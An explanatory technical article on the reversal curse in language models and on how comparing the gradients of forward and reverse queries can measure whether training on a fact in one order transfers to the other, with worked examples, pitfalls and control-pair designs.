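# Comparing forward and reverse training gradients to test whether a language model learns a fact in both directions

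## Facts learned in one direction, and what a gradient comparison can show

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on a fact in one order to answer valid questions about it in the other order. A model may learn from dozens of sentences that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, directed *A Journey Through Time*. It can then complete a sentence that opens with her name but fail to name her when the prompt mentions only the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues first described and named the problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported the same failure a few days later in models they had trained from scratch.

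Researchers can study the problem during training by comparing gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter, showing how a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error on a query. Researchers compute one gradient for the forward query, which follows the trained order, and one for the reverse query, which follows an order absent from training. The gradient cosine measures how closely the two gradients agree in direction, from -1 to 1. A positive value means that a small training step on the forward fact also reduces the error on the reverse query. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to masked diffusion models, a family of language models with a much weaker reversal curse than the usual models, which predict text from left to right.

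### The first experiments

Berglund and colleagues wanted facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, so they had GPT-4 write fictitious names, each paired with a description. They randomly divided the pairs into three groups of 30. Training sentences about the first group always put the name before the description, and those about the second group always put the description first. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents. They never tested this third group, but included it hoping that a model would learn the general pattern that such facts appear in both orders. With 30 paraphrases of each fact per order, the training set contained 3,600 short documents.

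Training was forward-only for the two tested groups. Each fact appeared in only one order, so the model could succeed on the other order only through transfer, and almost none occurred. When prompted in the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts about the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of prompts about the name-first facts. (Descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word than names.) On reversed prompts, accuracy was 0.1% for the description-first facts and 0.0% for the name-first facts. Reverse accuracy also stayed near zero with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, with Meta's Llama-7b, and with a larger dataset of 40,000 documents.

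Exact-match accuracy can miss partial learning, because a model could have become more likely to give the right name without yet producing it. Berglund and colleagues therefore also prompted the model with the description from each name-first fact and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four model sizes, with three training runs of each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

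This is better evidence than the accuracy scores, but its sensitivity is limited because each run compared only 30 facts and the noise was large. In one run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two averages differed by 0.99, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, but the p-value was still 0.11. The experiment rules out anything like normal learning of the reverse direction, but it could have missed a small amount of transfer.

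The second experiment used real people, the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. GPT-4 was asked for their parents and identified them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child–parent pairs. It was then asked ten times to name a child of each parent, and it gave at least one correct answer for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

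The two percentages are not quite comparable, since the second question covers only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied. Its score in the first direction on those pairs is 100% by construction. A larger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and Berglund and colleagues say the experiment is not a direct test of the reversal curse. They suspect that the training text mentions celebrities before their parents far more often than after them, and the result is consistent with this. They also considered whether GPT-4 had learned to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama-1 base models, which had received no such training, showed the same gap.

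The same caution applies to newer systems. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) that GPT-5 without extended reasoning recalled 82.9% of known Wikipedia facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. We can infer little about transfer from this gap, because the training text may well have stated many of the facts in both orders.

### What counts as a reversal

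Language models can usually reverse a fact that is given in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a statement in the prompt with three worked examples of the task, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly in at least 96% of cases. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data. Using the celebrity dataset, they either placed the whole training set in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on it, which means they continued its training on those documents. The model was nearly perfect on reversals with the data in the prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

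That near-zero score is below chance, since the test was a choice among four names and guessing would have scored 25%. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always favoured names it had practised producing during training, whatever the description. The tested names had only ever come first in their sentences, so the model rarely chose them. The low score therefore reflects a bias towards certain outputs and is not evidence that training weakened the link from description to name.

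The reversal curse concerns recall from the weights, the parameters adjusted in training, when the prompt does not restate the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, treat it as one clear symptom of a broader gap between the flexible use of information in a prompt and the rigid use of information in the weights. Letting a model reason before it answers narrows the gap but does not close it. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes models that learned to propose candidate names and then check each one against what they could recall about that person. This worked to some extent on the celebrity reversals, though less well than having the data in the prompt. The method replaces one reverse query with several forward ones, so it can work even if the weights hold no usable link in the reverse direction.

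Neighbouring facts can have a similar effect. In a second dataset, which used nonsense words for a hierarchy of animals and objects, Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone produced more correct reversals than expected by chance. They suggest that other statements in the training set helped the model infer the reversals indirectly. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may use "eagles have wings" to infer that "eagles are a type of bird". Isolated facts, such as those about the invented celebrities, make a cleaner test because they don't allow this kind of inference.

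The reverse query also has to be valid. "A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand, and simply exchanging two names in a sentence often makes it false. If Alice's child is Bob, it follows that Bob's parent is Alice, not that Bob's child is Alice. Jeon and colleagues write a trained fact as $A\,R\,B$ and its reversal as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of the relation $R$. The inverse of "child of" is "parent of", and a symmetric relation such as "friend of" is its own inverse. A model that inferred "Bob's child is Alice" from "Alice's child is Bob" would be making an error they call over-reversal.

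A valid reversal therefore changes both the relation word and the order of the names, and a failure could come from either. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two by training small left-to-right models on synthetic family relations. Some families appeared with both "father" and "son" statements, others with only one. For a family where the text said only that A is the father of B, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?", with accuracy above 95% under the best training conditions. That question requires the inverse relation but keeps A ahead of B. When a query put B first, accuracy dropped sharply. At least in these small models, then, reversal fails because of the order of the names rather than the meaning of the inverse word.

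### How the two families of model learn

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compares those probabilities with real text using a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 when the correct token had probability 0.5 and 4.61 when it had probability 0.01.

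The model's parameters, written together as $\theta$, may number in the billions. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, has one entry per parameter, and each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the rest stayed put. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its slope,

$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

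where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training consists of a great many such steps on different pieces of text.

The two families differ in which predictions enter the loss. A left-to-right model, also called autoregressive, predicts each token from the tokens before it. For a text $x^1, x^2, \dots, x^L$ its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{left-to-right}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}).$$

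The sentence "Alice's child is Bob" trains such a model to produce "Bob" from "Alice's child is", but not to produce "Alice" from text containing "Bob", because "Bob" comes after "Alice".

A masked diffusion model learns by restoring missing tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a well-known example, LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. For each training text they drew a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hid each token with probability $t$. The model then had to predict all the hidden tokens from whatever remained visible, on either side. With $x_t$ for the partly masked text, the loss is

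$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over texts, masking rates and random masks. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the fact that a low masking rate leaves fewer tokens to predict. To write text, the model starts from an answer made up entirely of masks, predicts every token at once, keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. LLaDA can choose what to keep by confidence, masking again the tokens about which its predictions were least certain.

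Random masking will sometimes hide "Alice" and leave "Bob" visible, so the model has to fill in the blank in "BLANK's child is Bob". Many researchers treat this as practice for the reverse query and use it to explain why the reversal curse is weaker in masked diffusion models. Jeon and colleagues object that this explanation skips a step. The reverse query, "Bob's parent is BLANK", also requires the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob", but "Bob" is now to the left of the blank, an arrangement that never occurred in training for this fact. The loss does not require improvement on the first prompt to carry over to the second.

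The term "forward query" therefore means different things for the two families of models. A left-to-right model predicts Bob from Alice in the forward query and Alice from Bob in the reverse query, so the target and evidence swap. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison for masked diffusion models, the model predicts Alice from Bob in both queries, which differ in the positions of the names and the wording of the relation. In this respect, the masked diffusion model has an easier problem.

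### From a training step to the gradient cosine

Whether a forward step carries over to the reverse query is something one can calculate. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}$ be the losses on the two queries, and suppose the model takes a single step on the forward one, so that the parameters change by $-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}$. For a small enough change, any smooth loss behaves almost like a straight slope: it changes by the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's slope times the distance that the parameter has moved. Applied to the reverse loss, this gives

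$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}(\theta^{+}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}(\theta) = -\eta\,\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}\rangle + O(\eta^2).$$

The angle brackets stand for the gradient inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The last term collects the effects of curvature, which shrink with the square of the step size and are negligible when the step is small. A positive inner product means that the forward step lowers the reverse loss, and a negative one means that it raises it. The expansion is ordinary calculus, and earlier work, such as *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), used it to trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples.

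If a model has two parameters, with forward gradient $(3, 4)$ and reverse gradient $(4, 3)$, the inner product of the gradients is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$. A forward step with $\eta = 0.01$ moves the parameters by $(-0.03, -0.04)$, which changes the reverse loss by about $4 \times (-0.03) + 3 \times (-0.04) = -0.24$. The forward loss falls by about 0.25, so nearly all of the benefit carries over. If the reverse gradient is $(4, -3)$ instead, the inner product is $12 - 12 = 0$. The change in the first parameter then lowers the reverse loss by as much as the change in the second raises it, so to first order nothing transfers, even though both queries depend on both parameters.

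The size of the inner product depends on how long the gradients are as well as on how well they agree. (The length of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Gradient lengths vary a great deal between examples, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few examples with very large gradients can look far more influential than they are. Lengths also change during training. Once a model predicts the forward answer with near certainty, the forward loss has almost no slope left, and the inner product shrinks towards zero whatever the directions of the two gradients. Dividing by both lengths removes these effects and gives the gradient cosine:

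$$\cos(\text{fwd}, \text{rev}) = \frac{\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}\rVert}.$$

The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. The cosine of $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$ is 0.

The division also discards the gradients' lengths. With a reverse gradient of $(0.04, 0.03)$ the cosine is still 0.96, but the same forward step now lowers the reverse loss by only 0.0024. The cosine gives the sign of the transfer and how closely the gradients' directions agree, but the size of the transfer also depends on their lengths. Even the larger reduction of 0.24 is modest. It multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 1.27, which would take a name from 1% to 1.27%. A model that always outputs its most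 likely answer would still get the question wrong, so exact-match accuracy would not change. The gradient comparison has an advantage over the 2023 tests here because it can detect transfer long before any answer changes.

The inner product is also symmetric, so at a given setting of the parameters, a forward step helps the reverse query as much as an equal-sized reverse step would help the forward query. The reversal curse is asymmetric because the training data supply only forward steps.

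Berglund and colleagues did not measure any of this, but their brief sketch of a possible explanation points towards it. They suggest that training on "A is B" may alter the model's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense for the same update to also store information about A with the representation of B. But they write that "the gradient update is myopic", meaning that it depends on predicting B from A, not on having to predict A from B later.

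This correctly describes how every model trained by gradient descent computes an update, including masked diffusion models, so it cannot by itself explain why one family reverses facts better than another. An update computed without regard to the reverse query may still improve the model's answer to it, if both queries rely on the same parameters and improve when those parameters move in the same direction. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model might have learned to store information about A and B symmetrically. The inner product measures whether the update also helps with the reverse query. A value near zero would mean that the update leaves the reverse answer about where it was, and a positive value would mean that the update improves it.

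However, a positive value may have nothing to do with the fact in question. Training on any sentence about invented celebrities might make all their names more likely, including the correct one. Berglund and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the correct name with a random one. The corresponding safeguard for gradients is a control pair, which consists of two queries about unrelated facts. The cosine between their gradients measures how much similarity arises without a shared fact.

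## How the forward–reverse gradient cosine is measured

Jeon and colleagues measured the gradient cosine on a small one-layer masked diffusion model and on two large ones, LLaDA and Dream. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Write a forward query and a reverse query for each fact. For the training sentence "Alice's child is Bob", they are "BLANK's child is Bob" and "Bob's parent is BLANK". The correct answer to both is Alice.
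2. Train the model on the forward sentences only, saving its parameters at regular intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint every 10.
3. Load a checkpoint, run the forward query and compute the loss on the correct answer. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works back from this loss through the layers and produces one slope per parameter. Store the slopes without updating the model.
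4. Clear the gradient from memory and do the same for the reverse query, with the parameters unchanged.
5. Join the slopes of all trainable parameters into one long vector per query, in the same order both times.
6. Compute the gradient inner product of the two vectors, then divide it by both their lengths to get the cosine.
7. Repeat for every fact and every checkpoint. Average the cosines across facts, and plot the averages beside the model's probability of the correct answer on the forward and reverse queries.

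Small mistakes can produce a false positive. Common software libraries add each new gradient to the one already in memory, so unless the forward gradient is cleared in step 4, the "reverse" vector will include it. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length would then have a cosine of 0.71 instead of 0. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be off for both queries so that they run through the same network.

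The probability curves in step 7 are used to check the gradients, since they show whether the reverse answer became more likely over the whole run. In the one-layer experiments, each sequence holds one target, one evidence token and placeholders everywhere else. Jeon and colleagues averaged the probabilities over every placement of the two tokens, so that no single position skews the result. A sequence of ten positions has 45 placements in each order. Jeon and colleagues drew the cosines as box plots, which show the spread as well as the typical value.

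### Which token each query predicts

In Jeon and colleagues' same-target design, both queries have Alice as the target token and Bob as the evidence token. A left-to-right model requires a swapped-target design, in which the tokens switch roles between the two queries. Berglund and colleagues were discussing swapped targets when they called the update myopic.

The design changes the meaning of the cosine, because two queries with the same target have similar gradients at the model's output whatever they are about. Backpropagation starts from the output error, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. If the correct token has probability $p$, its entry is $-(1-p)$, and the other entries are positive and add up to $1-p$. For two queries with the same target, the target entries alone contribute $(1-p_{\text{fwd}})(1-p_{\text{rev}})$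 to the inner product of the errors, and the other entries can only add to this. Each error is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$ long. It follows that

$$\cos(\text{errors}) \ge \frac{(1-p_{\text{fwd}})(1-p_{\text{rev}})}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_{\text{fwd}})\cdot\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_{\text{rev}})} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Swapped targets have no such floor. Suppose neither name appeared in a model's training data, and the model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. Each error is then close to -1 at the target and close to 0 everywhere else. So even before the model learns anything about Alice or Bob, the cosine between the errors is near 1 if the targets match and near 0 if they differ.

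The full gradient also depends on the rest of the network, so a same-target pair can still have a low or even negative cosine. But the two designs start from different baselines, and a value of 0.3 from a masked model is not comparable with 0.3 from a left-to-right one. Jeon and colleagues report gradient cosines for their masked models and compare those models with left-to-right ones by probability and accuracy. (Left-to-right models have no blanks, so for the probabilities in the one-layer experiments they cut the prompt off just before the answer's position.)

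A fairer gradient comparison is possible because a masked diffusion model can fill either blank. Researchers could give it "Alice's child is BLANK" and "Bob's parent is BLANK", which would let them compute a swapped-target cosine for both model families. The same-target design has no left-to-right counterpart, because nothing about Bob comes before Alice in the training sentence.

### Which parameters to include

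In the one-layer model, "all trainable parameters" means the whole network. In the large models, which Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, it means only the small adapters that LoRA trains alongside the frozen original weights. Each adapter is the product of two narrow matrices. With the rank of 32 used here, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 262,144 parameters, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million.

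The first version of their paper, from February 2026, places the adapters on the attention projection matrices, so the LLaDA cosine leaves out the feed-forward layers. This gap is notable because, as Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, earlier research often located factual associations in a few of the middle feed-forward layers. The adapter cosine is still the right one for predicting transfer in this run, because the other weights are frozen. It is weaker evidence about how LLaDA stored facts in its original training, when all its weights could change.

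Pooling all layers into one vector can also hide differences between them. If $f_\ell$ and $r_\ell$ are the parts of the forward and reverse gradients $f$ and $r$ that belong to layer $\ell$, the pooled cosine is a weighted sum of the layers' own cosines:

$$\cos(f, r) = \sum_\ell \frac{\lVert f_\ell\rVert\,\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}\,\cos(f_\ell, r_\ell).$$

Layers with long gradients dominate the pooled cosine. If both gradients have length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 in one layer, and length 1 and a cosine of -0.9 in another, the pooled cosine is 0.29, which doesn't show that the two queries conflict in the second layer.

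*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found such a difference between layers while studying a different question. It compares the gradients of training examples with the direction that would undo a model's safety training. In the final layers, examples with large gradients matched this direction slightly better than examples with moderate gradients (0.119 versus 0.104 in one group of attention weights in Qwen2.5). There was no difference in the middle layers.

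Reporting the cosine with and without the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector, would show how much the result depends on them. Two queries that share a word, even "is", both change that word's row, so their gradients overlap there. For the reversal curse, some of this overlap could be genuine, because both queries contain "Bob". *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) left this table out and used every other parameter to trace a model's answers back to its training text.

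### Averaging and answer length

Step 7 averages the cosines of individual facts. Averaging the gradients first and then taking a single cosine can give a very different number. Suppose a component common to all queries accounts for 10% of each gradient's squared length, and the rest is specific to one query and perpendicular to everything else. The forward–reverse cosine is then 0.1 for every fact, the same as for two unrelated facts, so a fact's forward and reverse gradients share nothing specific to that fact. Averaging the gradients shrinks the query-specific parts but leaves the common component intact. Averaging over 8 facts raises the cosine to 0.47, and averaging over 100 raises it to 0.92.

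Averaging first is the wrong choice for testing whether a model stores one fact in a form that works in both orders. It makes sense when the goal is to help with a whole task. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used it to select training data for a skill from a handful of examples of that skill.

When a name spans several tokens, a model may get some of them right without knowing who is whose parent. For example, one of Jeon and colleagues' training items pairs Craig Hemsworth with his child Chris Hemsworth, and a model can get "Hemsworth" right by copying the surname from the prompt. If the loss covers the whole name, the gradients may partly reflect this copying skill, which is useful for every family in the dataset. Computing the loss on the first name alone avoids this but ignores errors later in the name.

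Studies also differ in how they combine the losses on an answer's tokens. Chang and colleagues add them up, while Xia and colleagues average them. For a given answer, this choice changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it affects the inner product but not the cosine. Xia and colleagues found that averaged gradients get shorter as answers get longer, which made the inner product favour short training examples, so they switched to the cosine.

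### Raw gradients and the optimiser's step

The inner product of two raw gradients gives the first-order effect of plain gradient descent. Jeon and colleagues, however, fine-tuned their large models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It then moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\Gamma$, where $\Gamma = m/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Following Xia and colleagues' derivation, the effect of a forward step on the reverse loss becomes

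$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}(\theta^{+}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}, \Gamma_{\text{fwd}}\rangle.$$

The inner product of the reverse gradient with the Adam-scaled forward gradient $\Gamma_{\text{fwd}}$ can have the opposite sign from the raw inner product. Suppose the forward gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the reverse gradient is $(1, -2)$. Their raw inner product is $3 - 2 = 1$, so a plain gradient descent step on the forward loss lowers the reverse loss. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same distance regardless of the size of its gradient, so $\Gamma_{\text{fwd}}$ is roughly $(1, 1)$. Its inner product with the reverse gradient is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the reverse loss rises.

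Xia and colleagues therefore compare the raw gradient of the query on which they want the model to improve with the Adam step for a training example. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses the same method, summing the cosines over checkpoints with weights set by the learning rate. For reversal, this would mean comparing the raw reverse gradient with the forward Adam step. However, $m$ still contains gradients from earlier batches, so part of the step is unrelated to the fact being tested. Jeon and colleagues compare the raw gradients of the two losses, so their cosines describe a hypothetical plain gradient step rather than the AdamW steps that trained LLaDA and Dream.

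Researchers can avoid the approximation by taking an actual training step. Chang and colleagues did this in their "tail-patch" test, training the final model for a single step on one example and measuring how much the probability of the target answer changed. To test the reversal curse this way, researchers would start from a checkpoint with the optimiser's saved state, take a training step on the forward version of a fact, record the change in the reverse loss, and restore the checkpoint before testing the next fact.

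### Projecting gradients to save memory

One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. It is feasible to compare one forward gradient with one reverse gradient, but not to store the gradients of hundreds of facts and compare them all with each other. Baser and colleagues instead compared the model's internal activations at one layer, which was 2.74 times faster and reduced peak memory by a factor of 2.85.

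Random projection is the usual way to shrink gradients for storage. Xia and colleagues restricted the gradient to LoRA adapters, which are less than 2% of the size of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then multiplied it by a matrix of random +1 and -1 entries, which reduced it to 8,192 numbers. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections approximately preserve inner products with high probability. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error in the cosine is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions kept, or 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions and 0.004 for 65,536.

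The first version of Jeon and colleagues' paper cites this lemma in a proof that two similar output errors remain similar after passing back through the model's output matrix. But they don't describe projecting the gradients themselves, so their cosines should be free of this error.

### When the gradients vanish

The cosine can stay high after the gradients have become too small to matter. For example, suppose a model chooses between Alice and two wrong names. Early in training, it gives Alice a probability of 0.2 and each wrong name 0.4 on both queries. The output error is $(-0.8, 0.4, 0.4)$ for both, so the cosine is 1 and the inner product is 0.96. Later, the model gives Alice 0.99 on the forward query and 0.5 on the reverse query, with the rest split evenly between the wrong names. The errors are now $(-0.01, 0.005, 0.005)$ and $(-0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$. The cosine is still 1, but the inner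 product is 0.0075, less than a hundredth of its earlier value.

At this point more forward training can hardly help the reverse query, but transfer would still appear to be at full strength in a plot of the cosine alone. Plotting the inner product and both gradient lengths as well avoids this problem. Jeon and colleagues plotted the inner product for LLaDA beside the cosine in the first version of their paper. For sets of examples, *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) instead divides by the average gradient length of the whole set, so that a pair of tiny gradients has little effect on the result.

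### Control pairs

Whether a cosine of 0.2 is large depends on the cosine for unrelated facts. Comparing it with the cosine between random directions is far too generous a test, because two gradients from the same model are not random directions. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.001 for a million parameters. By that test, 0.2 would be 200 standard deviations above the mean.

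Shared wording is one reason, since all queries about parents use nearly the same sentence. Chang and colleagues had this problem when searching for the training examples that most influenced a factual answer. Even after several corrections, many of the top matches mainly resembled the question's template. They had to reduce the weight of the gradient components that were strongest across the whole set of questions, about 1,000 out of 65,536.

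Frequent output tokens have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers two unrelated questions by giving "the" a probability of 0.5 and spreading the rest thinly over other tokens. Each output error is about -1 at its own target and 0.5 at "the". The inner product is 0.25 and each squared length is 1.25, so the cosine between the errors is 0.2. It is positive only because training has to lower the probability of "the" in both cases.

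Even contradictory statements can have very similar gradients. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited models to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The gradients for such sentences were closely aligned with the gradients for their negations, and the edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The edit carried over to the negated sentence, as the high cosine predicted, but the models repeated the answer word regardless of what the sentence meant.

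A control pair should therefore resemble the real pair in everything except the shared fact. If Carol is the parent of Dan, the simplest control compares "BLANK's child is Bob", with the answer Alice, and "Dan's parent is BLANK", with the answer Carol. This controls for the template, but not for the shared target, which alone makes the cosine of the output errors at least 0.5. A stricter control computes the gradient for "Dan's parent is BLANK" with Alice as the answer, so that only the evidence differs. Another control keeps Bob as the evidence but treats Carol as his parent. If the real pair has a clearly higher cosine than all of these controls, the excess is specific to the link between Alice and Bob.

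The simplest controls take little extra computation because they reuse gradients the experiment has already produced. Jeon and colleagues' Parent–Child dataset has 250 pairs, so its 500 gradients allow 250 real comparisons and 62,250 mismatched ones. The mismatched set would have to exclude comparisons between pairs from the same family.

Jeon and colleagues report no control pairs. Their positive cosines are evidence that a forward step would help the reverse query, but without a baseline they don't show how much of that help is specific to the fact. Earlier work did make such comparisons. *Stiffness* (2019) compares gradient overlap within a class of examples with overlap between classes. Qin and colleagues separately examined facts that an edit should not change and found no significant correlation between the gradient cosine and the change in the model's answers. They also computed cosines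 for wrong answers. For a question about DiCaprio's language, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic", was.

Baser and colleagues tested the cosine on 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an edited fact and a different, unedited one. Its rank correlation with the size of the change in the unedited fact ranged from 0.31 to 0.69, depending on the model, the editing method and the measure of change. These editing methods do not take ordinary gradient steps, so the moderate correlations are not a direct test of the first-order formula. But they show that cosines between different facts vary in ways that partly predict real side effects, so the baseline has to be measured on control pairs rather than set to zero.

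## Earlier uses of gradient similarity to study generalisation

Researchers had compared gradients to study generalisation for years before Jeon and colleagues did so for masked diffusion models. The closest precedent is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023). They estimated how much individual training texts contribute to a language model's answers and found that a text contributes far less when its key phrases appear in the opposite order to the query.

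### Influence as a weighted inner product

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if its training set contained one more copy of a given text. Retraining the model for every text would cost far too much, so the estimate uses gradients. For a query made up of a prompt and a completion, the score is

$$\text{influence} = \langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{query}},\; (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\rangle.$$

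Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}$ is the negative log-probability of the completion and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the training text. The matrix $G$ approximates the curvature of the loss on the existing training data, meaning how quickly the gradient of that loss changes as the parameters change. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from becoming too large in directions with almost no curvature. Without the inverse matrix, the formula would be the ordinary gradient inner product.

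Dividing by the curvature accounts for how much the other training data limits changes to each parameter. Suppose the query gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the text's gradient is $(2, -1)$. Their inner product is $4 - 1 = 3$, so a small step on the text helps the query. Suppose also that the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. Much of the other data depends on the first parameter, so one extra text would barely shift its final value. The influence is $4/10 - 1/1 = -0.6$, so adding the text would make the completion less likely.

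For a model with billions of parameters, $G$ would have billions of rows and columns. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's block of $G$ from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and each small matrix has a million. EK-FAC then rescales the block to match the gradients' actual spread in each direction.

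They applied this only to the feed-forward layers and treated the attention layers as fixed. The first version of Jeon and colleagues' paper leaves the feed-forward layers out of its LLaDA cosines, so the two studies measured separate parts of the network.

The theory behind influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. Earlier studies had found that influence scores often fail to predict how a model changes when it is retrained without an example. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the scores more narrowly, as the effect of fitting one more text while penalising changes to the parameters and to the model's predictions on its other training data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise treats influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining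 without it.

An influence score estimates a text's effect on a trained model, accounting for the rest of what the model has learned. A gradient cosine describes one small step at one point in training, without accounting for the other data or measuring the size of the effect.

Grosse and colleagues compared curvature-weighted EK-FAC scores and plain inner products with the result of directly optimising the narrower objective. The EK-FAC scores matched that result better in the model they used, which had 810 million parameters. The top EK-FAC texts also clearly shared words with the query, while the texts with the highest inner products had no noticeable connection to it. Very long gradients may explain some of those high inner products.

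### The word-order test

Grosse and colleagues studied four left-to-right models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of pretraining text, each 512 tokens long. One query had the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". In the most influential passages, a phrase similar to "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name.

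Real passages differ in many ways besides word order, so Grosse and colleagues isolated its effect by writing artificial passages and computing their influence without training on them. They invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and queried the model for his name. Passages that gave the description and then the name had high influence, even when reworded. Changing the meaning lowered the influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero. The sentence "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much lower influence than the same fact in the query's order, but still above zero.

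This remaining influence did not depend on the fact, since the score hardly changed when Grosse and colleagues removed the description from the reversed sentence and kept the name. This comparison serves as a control pair because it keeps the target and removes the link to the evidence. The result makes sense because a left-to-right model has to predict "Zorald Pfaff" at the start of the reversed sentence, so training on that sentence makes the name somewhat more likely in any context. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same pattern.

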